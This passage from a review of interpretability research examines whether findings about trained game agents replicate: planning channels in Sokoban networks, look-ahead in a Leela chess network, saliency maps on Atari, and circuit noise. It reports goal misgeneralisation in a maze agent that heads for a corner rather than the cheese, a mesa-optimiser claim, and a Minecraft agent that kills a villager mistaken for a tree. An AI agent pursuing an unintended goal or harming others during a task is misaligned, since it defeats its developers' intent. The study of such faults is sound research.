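| Observation | 8-by-8 symbolic board | 10-by-10 colour image with a border of wall |
| Cost of each step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Standing still | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |
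| Agent concept | Direction of arrival at a square | Direction of departure from a square |
| Data for fitting the probes | Ordinary levels | Hard levels, without the first five steps |
| Activations edited | Cell state of one layer | Cell and output states of all three layers |
| Method | Add the probe's vector | Make the smallest change that gives the probe a chosen score, and set the other directions' scores to zero |
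| Squares edited | The short route and the start of the long one | The current square of the agent or box |
| Duration | Repeated over many steps | One decision at a time |
| Test levels | Handcrafted, with two open routes | Standard hard levels |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's action changes as intended |

Batch size, regularisation and the settings for estimating future return also differed. Agreement between the teams is informative because the finding held despite all these differences. The differences also make a disagreement much harder to trace to a cause, although the papers contain evidence about some of the possible explanations.

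The number of edited squares probably matters a lot. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long route, without adding "never" to the short one, success fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares, which resembles this weaker version, and they suggest that contradictory information on the unedited squares may disrupt the network.

The choice of level matters too. On a simple level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could make their own agent follow either one by editing its planned moves, so a difference between the two networks can't be the whole explanation. These were illustrative examples, though, and the team gives no success rate.

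The choice of concept may account for part of the gap. The second paper says its agent-move concept is the same as the first paper's, but one is the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the other is the direction of its arrival. Bush and colleagues tested both on their agent, and their smallest probes decoded the direction of arrival moderately better.

Taufeeque and colleagues released their networks, so researchers could distinguish between these explanations without training new ones. They could apply the multi-square edits to one of the released networks on the handcrafted levels, then change the levels, the concept and the number of squares one at a time. If the multi-square edits also failed on the handcrafted levels, differences in training would become the most likely explanation.

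### Reading the plan from single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues returned to the second team's DRC(3,3) checkpoint and found they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty store future box pushes, each for one direction, so a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Ten store the agent's moves in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the agent's next move and 21 have no clear meaning.

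Because the plan is in individual channels, the weights between those channels show how the network builds the plan. In a simplified case, a corridor has six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 5. First, the weights that process the image activate "box right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 5, next to the target. *Plan extension kernels* then pass the activation to neighbouring squares, forwards from 1 to 2 and backwards from 5 to 4. Another update fills in square 3, which joins the two halves.

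Separate kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. At a wall the activation becomes negative, and the extension kernels carry it back along the path, erasing the last few squares. The network can then develop an alternative path, which amounts to backtracking. When two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one is left, which is called *winner-takes-all*.

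Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times without their plans interfering. The box plan feeds into the agent-move channels, which feed into the channels for the next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by erasing what selected channels had stored from the previous step and letting the network recompute what it could from the board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To control for group size, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels. This reduced the success rate by 41.3%, so size does not fully explain the difference between the groups.

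They then edited the channels directly and tested whether this could make the agent take a different action, using the earlier paper's lenient count.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, final stage | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, earlier stage | 98.9% |
| Box and agent-move channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-move channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe, from the earlier paper | 82.5% |
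| Agent-move probe, from the earlier paper | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning because those channels hold only the agent's next move. The most informative change is for agent moves, where success rose from 20.7% to 53.2% in the same network. The researchers think the earlier probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Much of the weakness of the original result therefore came from the analysis, not the agent.

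Agent-move channels still had less effect than box channels. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that agent-move channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that the test also included moves when it was pushing one. This explanation fits the mechanism, in which the box plan determines where the agent has to push, but it remains a conjecture until someone scores the two kinds of move separately.

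Two further experiments tested the account of the kernels. On transitions from 512 levels, the team looked for places where part of a plan faded next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels, in which competition between directions also produces negative values. The second experiment used the account to repair a failure, which is a harder test than fitting existing data. Plans fade with distance on boards larger than those used in training, so the team multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, having previously failed beyond 15 by 15.

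### Which results hold under new seeds

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained with different seeds. They used a program to label channels rather than labeling every one by hand again. The program scored how well each channel predicted future moves, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and labeled those that scored above 0.95.

| Network | Box channels | Agent-move channels | Long-term | Short-term |
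|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Seed 2 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Seed 3 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Seed 4 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Seed 5 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

All five networks had both short-term and long-term path channels. The counts depend on both the seed and the labelling method. In the original network, the program found 31 box channels, whereas manual inspection had found 20, perhaps because the program included some that combine several directions. The program's F1 score against the manual labels was 73.7% for box and agent-move channels.

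The team also averaged the kernels between the labelled channels and found the forward and backward extension patterns in every network. The evidence for winner-takes-all is slightly less clear, because its pattern appears in "most networks" according to the text but in all of them according to the figure caption.

These checks do test retraining, and they match channels by function rather than by channel number. But they cover only what the channels predict and how the weights look. The erasure experiment, the channel edits, the backtracking test and the repair for large boards all come from the original network, so it is still unknown whether editing the channels steers a retrained agent equally well. The checks are good evidence that this training recipe tends to produce path channels and extension kernels, though four successes out of four would not be surprising even if only half of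 its agents had them.

Each team also used only one training seed to measure when the structures form. In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern was in place after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. Bush and colleagues saved their agent every million steps and found that its plan representations formed mostly within the first 50 million, along with its ability to benefit from extra thinking time. Both runs suggest that the structures form early in training.

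### The dispute over search

The teams agree that the network represents a plan but disagree in how they describe the process that produces it. Bush and colleagues watched the probes' arrows change from tick to tick and saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. Some routes changed after they ran into an obstacle. Bush and colleagues described this process as a parallel, two-directional search. Their evidence was a set of example levels, supported by the finding that the agent needed more thinking time on levels with longer corridors.

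In their first paper, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which a search algorithm generates several plans, predicts the outcome of each and selects the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) doesn't do this. Probes on the whole board recovered the network's estimate of its future return almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares on the planned route. Probes on single squares showed no sign of separate values for competing plans. The thinking time a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm.

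Neither result was strong evidence of absence. A probe can miss a quantity that the network stores in another form, and the comparison with A\* shows only that the network doesn't search the way A\* does. The authors acknowledged that it might search with a different heuristic.

The follow-up showed that competing plans exist side by side in this network. The first paper had been unable to show this, which was one of the main reasons for doubt. On a level with two equally good routes, the path channels initially represented both, and a winner-takes-all mechanism then eliminated one. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes remained active.

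It is less clear that the network compares the plans' values. In one test, the researchers started its memory with two partial routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter one. Activation strength and the order in which routes connect seem to determine which route the network chooses, and it usually finds short routes because they tend to connect first. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the path channels do not represent that penalty.

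The authors still interpret the activations as something like a value function. They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. This matters for safety because such a system's goal could differ from the one its training rewarded. Their interpretation is reasonable if "value" can mean a learned preference that spreads along a path, but the evidence doesn't establish that the network predicts a return for each complete plan. The weights support the more modest description in the paper's abstract, a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm", and the evidence about what the network prefers comes from one checkpoint.

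Even that description is incomplete, because the authors can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change the network's plan.

### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues also tried their method on networks with other shapes. DRC(1,9) has one layer and nine ticks, while DRC(9,1) has nine layers and one tick, which makes it closer to an ordinary recurrent network. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Extra thinking time allowed DRC(9,1) to solve 5.3% more medium-difficulty levels, but DRC(1,9) only 0.8% more.

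Probes could read both concepts from both networks, and edits could steer both networks, but the plan's location varied. In DRC(3,3) it appeared in every layer, while in DRC(9,1) the probes found the box plan reliably only in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's plan in layers 8 and 9. Editing the box plan worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. A researcher who chose the layer by probe accuracy alone would have underestimated the causal effect.

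Bush and colleagues also trained a 24-block ResNet and found that probe accuracy peaked around block 10 for boxes and block 16 for agent moves. Edits worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate. For both the ResNet and DRC(9,1), they had to make the added vectors four times as large as for the main agent. The claim that the network contains a usable plan thus carried over, though the right layer and strength for an intervention changed.

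Taufeeque and colleagues probed a DRC(1,1) and a smaller ResNet of their own. The box probe, which predicts box movements, reached an F1 of 72.3% on the DRC(1,1) and 84.5% on the ResNet. Their DRC(1,1) also improved its plan when given thinking time and walked in circles, though its plans were less reliable far ahead. They don't report whether editing the plan changes behaviour in these two networks.

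All these architectures learned Sokoban, and each result comes from a single network. Bush and colleagues also did preliminary probing of a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, where the player collects food in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The game adds moving opponents, but it is still played on a grid where each move affects only nearby squares. A DRC's memory is well suited to such a game, so even a clear success there would not show whether agents learn to plan this way in environments without a grid.

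The table sets the main claims against the tests in these four papers.

| Claim | Reanalysis | New seeds, same recipe | Networks trained by another team | Other architecture or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra thinking time improves play | No test | Passed in five networks | Passed | Passed in other DRC sizes, with a very small gain in DRC(1,9) |
| Activations contain future box pushes | Passed, using single channels | Passed in four further networks | Passed | Passed in other DRC sizes and two ResNets |
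| Editing planned box pushes changes behaviour | Passed, using single channels | No test | Passed, with 49% success on hard levels | Passed in two DRC sizes and one ResNet |
| Editing the agent's planned moves changes behaviour | Stronger with channels (53%) than with probes (21%) | No test | Weak on hard levels (7%), with a different concept | Passed in two DRC sizes and one ResNet |
| Kernels extend plans from boxes and targets | No test | Passed, from the weights alone | No test of the weights | No test of the weights |
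| Negative activations cause backtracking | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| The agent walks in circles to gain time | Passed, using several measures | Passed with three seeds per setting | No test | Passed in DRC(1,1) |
| The network searches by comparing the values of plans | Disputed | No test | Disputed | No test |

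## Repeated studies of a single chess, maze or Minecraft network

The Sokoban team could run retraining checks because it had trained several networks of its own. Many interpretability studies instead use one network that someone else trained and released, and have no retrained copies to compare it with. Researchers can still repeat each other's work by testing that network on other inputs or with other methods. These tests can support checkpoint claims, such as that a mechanism exists or that an agent has a fault, but not recipe claims about how often new training runs would produce that mechanism or fault.

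### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the network also looks ahead without the search. The study used only the network's policy, which gives a probability for every legal move. A slightly smaller Leela network that plays using only its policy has reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs. The network in the study learned by imitating the results of searches that used an earlier Leela network, so reward influenced it only indirectly.

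The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determines how much information each square receives from every other square.

In one of the team's examples, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as a move, g6 is the target square of the first move and h4 of the third. If the network chooses the knight move because it has computed the rook move, information stored at h4 should affect its choice.

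The team tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that the solution no longer worked. They selected changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected a much weaker network, hoping to isolate whatever Leela does beyond simple pattern recognition. They then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered board into a run on the original board, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move,

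ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to that move. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's target, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

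The second line of evidence is that one attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often passes this information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight that links those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The team also found heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they took the heads for the piece that would land on the third move's target square and blocked them from passing on information from that square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

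Third, the team trained a probe to predict where the third move would go. It gives each square *y* a score

*s*(*y*) = (*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*t*))

where *h*(*y*) is the list of activations at that square, *t* is the target square of the first move, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12 the probe was right for 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

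Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. They don't fully exclude sophisticated pattern recognition, in which the network has learned that certain arrangements around h4 make a knight move to g6 strong. The comparison with the weaker network rules out only patterns that the weaker network has also learned. Jenner and colleagues call their findings an existence proof and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

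The choice of puzzles limits the claim further. The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500, removing those that were easy for the weaker network, those in which the opponent's reply was hard to predict, and those that Leela got wrong. Removing Leela's failures was reasonable, because there is no reason to expect a network to represent a solution it misses. But without them, the study can't show how often the same signs of look-ahead accompany a wrong move.

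The filter also favoured sacrifices. The first two moves ended on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing the one weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

### Longer and alternative lines of play

Cruz (2025) examined this dependence on puzzle type more closely in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The study is a reanalysis, since it used many of the same puzzles and the same copy of Leela, which Jenner's team had fine-tuned to ignore earlier positions in the game. It shows that the original description was too broad even for this one network.

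Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. In type 112, the first two moves end on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. L12H12 was the most important head for this type but mattered less for other types. When all three moves ended on one square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. When neither later move ended on the same square as the first, patching any single head had little effect.

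The study also examined the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the target of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle but had almost no effect in one type. Probes predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, though better than probes on a random network. "Seven moves ahead" therefore refers to the furthest move of which the study found any trace, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the third move.

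Jenner's team had studied only one line of play per puzzle and left open whether the network considers alternatives. Cruz used 609 puzzles with two promising lines and found that corrupting the squares relevant to one line often made the network switch to the other. This suggests that the network represents both lines. As in the dispute over search in Sokoban, that is a weaker claim than saying the network compares their values.

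### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles that the earlier filter had excluded. To read a policy from each layer, they used the *logit lens*, which skips the later layers and passes the layer's output directly to the part of the network that chooses moves. In some puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the correct move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output.

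They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles that met the other criteria for look-ahead studies, and 23,601 solved ones. The original network, before fine-tuning, gave these results:

| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of the third-move probe | 90% | 79% |
| Network's estimated chance of winning before the first move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| The same estimate after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

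The solved puzzles provide a second test of the original finding. The probe's 90% is close to the earlier 92%, even though the network was unmodified and the puzzles were not exactly the same. The two papers also give different cut-offs for what should be the same filter. Jenner's team required the weaker network to give the correct moves no more than 10% probability and the opponent's reply at least 50%, while Sandmann and colleagues give 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply. The result does not seem to depend on these details.

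The signs of look-ahead recurred on the forgotten puzzles with somewhat smaller causal effects, even though the network played another move every time. The target of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

The correct move might reach the top of a middle layer by luck, because the middle layers' policies are weak and often favour captures and checks, which make up most of the correct moves in these puzzles. Sandmann's team therefore tested whether the solutions depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move was still on top at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the L12H12 weight removed the correct move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% for zeroing all the other weights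 in that head. Look-ahead therefore contributed to a substantial share of these solutions. The true share could be higher if look-ahead also works through other routes in the network, but the test doesn't establish that it produced most of the solutions.

To explain why the network drops the solution, the team pointed to a preference for safe play that grows in the late layers. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the solution with a quiet move. The team tested this explanation by steering the network, adding a vector to the activations *h* at one layer:

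*h*′ = *h* + α · *m* · *g* / ‖*g*‖

Here *g* is the average direction that makes the network's moves score higher on a chosen concept, *m* is the average length of the activations, and α sets the strength of the change. The concepts came from an older chess program that judged positions with a handwritten formula. The network did best, solving 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, when the weight it gave to the opponent's threats was reduced at layer 13 with α = −0.5.

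That figure overstates how specific the repair is. The network had failed every forgotten puzzle, so steering could only improve its score on them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention solved 519 more but lost 129 that the network had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than release solutions the network had already found. Steering made play more aggressive, which helps in puzzles built around sacrifices. The experiment supports the view that caution causes many of the failures, but is weaker evidence that the network had fully worked out each solution, because the network still estimated a low chance of winning before the first move.

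A different team, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), reached a similar diagnosis for a newer Leela network called BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. In the position they examined most closely, BT4 gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for another move. They traced this to features that gave too much weight to defence. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one position, and the team didn't repeat the look-ahead tests.

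Sandmann's team checked four more Leela networks of various sizes and training generations, and all of them lost some solutions between the middle layers and the output, so forgotten puzzles are not peculiar to one checkpoint. The causal tests, however, cover only one network and its fine-tuned copy. Three papers on look-ahead use thousands of puzzles, but they show the mechanism at work in only one independently trained network.

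These studies also show that a mechanism can replicate while an inference from it to behaviour fails. The network can show signs of look-ahead and still not play the correct move, which someone who had read only the original study might not expect. Forgotten puzzles, in which the network doesn't play the correct move, make up 27% of the two sets combined (8,648 out of 32,249), and patching indicated look-ahead in 85.9% of those tested. Both sets contain unusually difficult positions, so the 27% is not a failure rate for ordinary chess. But in such positions, a monitor that detected look-ahead would be a poor guide to whether the network will play the correct move.

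### A maze agent and its cheese

Researchers have studied a maze agent that learned to reach a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

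Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this agent's network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. The team inspected these maps and picked out eleven channels that seemed to mark the cheese's location.

To test this, they replaced the activations of the eleven channels with activations from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the fork between the route to the cheese and the route to the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry information about the cheese, but other features of the maze also affect them.

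A broader test gave a weaker result. When the team replaced the channels' activations with ones from random mazes, the agent's action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% across every open square in 30 mazes. The change was 0.88% when the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, this second figure should have been close to zero. It was higher than the 0.60% for eleven randomly chosen channels, perhaps because the team had selected channels that matter more in general.

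The team could also steer the agent. Setting one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, although this worked less well far from the route to the top-right corner. They measured the effect on a path of *n* steps with

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where each *p* is the probability of taking the next step along the shortest path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, *P* averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are averages per step and should not be read as success rates. On a ten-step path with a *P* of 0.695, the agent would walk straight to the target only 2.6% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

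The training team had made 15 networks, each trained with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size, which allowed a limited check beyond one checkpoint. For the main network, a model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. Mini and colleagues fitted the same model to 13 of the networks, including the main one, using about 550 mazes for each. A negative coefficient means that the agent was less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grew.

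| Distance | Negative | Zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the fork to the cheese | 13 networks | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner | 13 networks | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line from the fork to the cheese | 9 networks | 3 | 1 |

The first two patterns are consistent, but the third is less so. The team's more surprising suggestion, that cheese attracts the agent when it looks close even if the walk is long, is based on the third. The two networks with the smallest training regions are missing because they didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right region.

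These comparisons concern behaviour. The team tested the cheese-tracking channels only in the main network, so it remains unknown whether the other networks have similar channels, how many they have or whether editing them would steer the agent. With only one network per placement, even a full comparison couldn't separate the effect of the cheese's placement from that of the seed.

### A Minecraft agent and a villager

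Retraining is much harder for an agent such as Video PreTraining (VPT), a network with 250 million weights that plays Minecraft from screen images. Its developers trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) analysed one released checkpoint.

The team suspected that the agent might recognise trees by superficial features, so they placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs and held it there with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. They concluded that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. The attacks clearly show a fault in this agent, but the explanation is less certain because the behaviour alone doesn't reveal how the network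 represents the villager.

The team also looked for the parts of the network that control attacks. In a recorded 300-frame episode, they set each of 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, in every frame. The most influential outputs in the first layer belonged to a head that Joseph and colleagues had singled out in 2023, so this finding held up in a reanalysis of the same agent. But no single output had much effect when the agent was nearly certain to attack or nearly certain not to. Joseph and colleagues had also found that disabling the whole head did not affect how well the agent completed its task.

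In a preliminary experiment, the team allowed the agent to attack only when it gave that action a probability of at least 99%. The agent stopped attacking the villager, but it later got stuck trying to dig through grass and did not complete the task.

Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat" and ask whether any of their analysis would apply beyond the checkpoint they studied. They expect that agents retrained with other seeds could react differently to the villager. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, an agent that follows written instructions, and easily got it to chop up village houses. This suggests similar mistakes may be common, but STEVE-1 is built on VPT, so it is not an independent second case.

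As with the Atari agents, a few episodes can mislead researchers about how a checkpoint usually behaves. The team gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table, but on the first attempt, before they had started recording, it picked them up, dropped them and went to look for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again. In most of the others, the agent used the logs and carried on with its task.

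A known fault at least gives developers something to test in the next version. If a new agent attacked the villager as often as VPT did, in 30% of episodes, it would go ten episodes without an attack only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so that result would be fairly strong evidence that the new agent's failure rate in this scene is lower than 30%. The same test would reveal little about a failure as rare as the dropped logs, because an agent with a failure rate of one in 500 would pass it 98% of the time.

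## Experiments that keep the network fixed and vary the analysis

Two researchers who study the same checkpoint can reach different conclusions because they choose different data, methods or thresholds. In the original Sokoban network, for example, edits to the agent's planned moves worked much more often when made using single channels than when made using probes. The most direct tests on agents concern saliency maps. The detailed measurements for circuits come from language models, where changing the prompts or settings can produce a largely different circuit from the same weights.

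### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. In all 46, researchers treated the highlighted areas as the focus of the agent's attention, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims came with any further experiment. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

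Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each explanation in three parts: which objects the saliency map highlights, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the map and the behaviour change as the explanation predicts. They changed the state of the game using a version of Atari in which researchers can set scores and positions, and the game then drew the new screen. Most methods of making saliency maps instead blur or cover some pixels, which gives the agent an image that the game could never display.

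In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular explanation of successful agents is that they learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. The map for one agent highlighted such a tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the team slid the wall sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the team also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but the original pattern didn't return.

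This result is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The map may still be accurate, because the agent may have responded to a gap only in certain places.

The team's second game, Amidar, involves covering a maze of passages while avoiding enemies. On the maps, the displayed score was often as prominent as the player's own figure. One possible explanation was that the agent had memorised a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. The team tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways:

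- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

They followed the agent for 1,000 steps under each condition and averaged the results over 50 samples. All four changes altered the reward it collected, usually because it died earlier, so the score influenced its play. But the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The map gave a fair hint that the score mattered but little indication of how much or why.

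Atrey and colleagues also tested an impression from watching Amidar, that enemies become more salient as they approach. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. They describe this as no correlation, which is slightly too strong, because one enemy's correlation was −0.28 and very unlikely to be due to chance. But when the researchers moved the enemies, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero and none was significant.

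"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot establish them. The evidence is narrower than the paper's survey of 46 claims might suggest, because the researchers trained their own agents and didn't retest the claims on the original networks.

### Whether the verdict on saliency held

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five saliency methods on DQN agents for four games. The researchers first checked whether the maps reflect what a network has learned. If they do, they should change when random weights replace the learned ones. The researchers replaced the weights one layer at a time, starting with the output, and ran the check on 1,000 states of each game.

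Most of the methods passed. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, which was designed for Atari agents and was one of the methods Atrey's team had used. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer, even though that layer most directly affects the agent's choice. The method blurs a small circle of the image and adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. When the researchers counted only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer.

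They then tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the agent's decisions. They hid the whole screen, uncovered it 84 pixels at a time from most to least salient, and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. A good map should score higher than a random one. The test itself involves choices, however. The researchers hid the screen with either black or random colours, and they measured either the estimated value of the situation or the *advantage* of the chosen action, meaning how much better it is than the situation's value. For Pac-Man, three of the methods and a random map scored as follows:

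| Output measured | Hidden with | Occlusion | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the situation | Black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Value of the situation | Random colours | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage of the action | Black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage of the action | Random colours | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Occlusion, which covers square patches of the screen in black, did much better than the random map in one row and worse in the next. When the researchers switched to grey patches, it scored 2.98 in the second row, but its results with black fell to about the level of a random map. No method did well on all the measures, even after the team tried 4,918 combinations of settings. A saliency map therefore depends on what replaces the hidden pixels, and a researcher has to decide which replacement is relevant.

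The distinction between value and advantage may also help explain the Amidar result. The score is a good indicator of how well a game is going, and most methods in the benchmark regularly highlighted it. SARFA, which measures effects specific to the chosen action, didn't highlight it in any of the maps that Huber and colleagues examined. A highlighted score may therefore reflect the agent's estimate of its prospects more than its choice of move.

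Newer methods have not settled the question. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduces a trained explainer called VisionMask and reports more faithful maps, but such comparisons depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a benchmark based on the survival game Crafter, makes much the same distinction as Atrey's team. It treats edits to the game state as faithful evidence because they are checked against the agent's own decisions, and treats scores for each input's importance as useful but possibly noisy.

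Explanations of a trained agent are hard to check because nobody knows the right one in advance. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) wrote two copies of the Atari console that reproduce all 64 supported games exactly and let researchers calculate gradients through every operation. Researchers can then compare an explanation of why a pixel appeared with what the program actually did. However, this tests explanation methods on the console, and a method that succeeds there may still fail on an agent's learned weights.

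### Finding the circuit again with different data

The circuit studies below used language models and image classifiers, not agents that play games. Their percentages should not be applied to agents, which have different architectures and tasks. The source of the problem is also present in agents, though, because researchers usually find circuits in them the same way, by scoring each connection on many inputs, averaging the scores, and keeping the connections above a threshold.

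The score of a connection comes from activation patching. If *x* is an ordinary input and *x*′ an altered one, the score is

*S* = *Y*(*x*, patched from *x*′) − *Y*(*x*)

where *Y* is the output of interest. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that this makes *S* a random variable, because it changes with the pair of inputs. Suppose that patching one connection in the grid agent lowers its preference for "up" by 1, 1, 3 and 3 on four pairs of boards. The average effect is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, or half of the average. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, exact scores often varied by about this much. A faster method that estimates the scores from gradients often had a standard deviation larger than the average.

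Averaging over many inputs removes much of this noise. With 100 pairs of boards, the average effect in the grid example would have a standard error of only 0.1. But the circuit can still change when connections score close to the threshold. If two connections have average scores of 2.00 and 1.95 and the threshold lies between them, a new sample can easily reverse their order.

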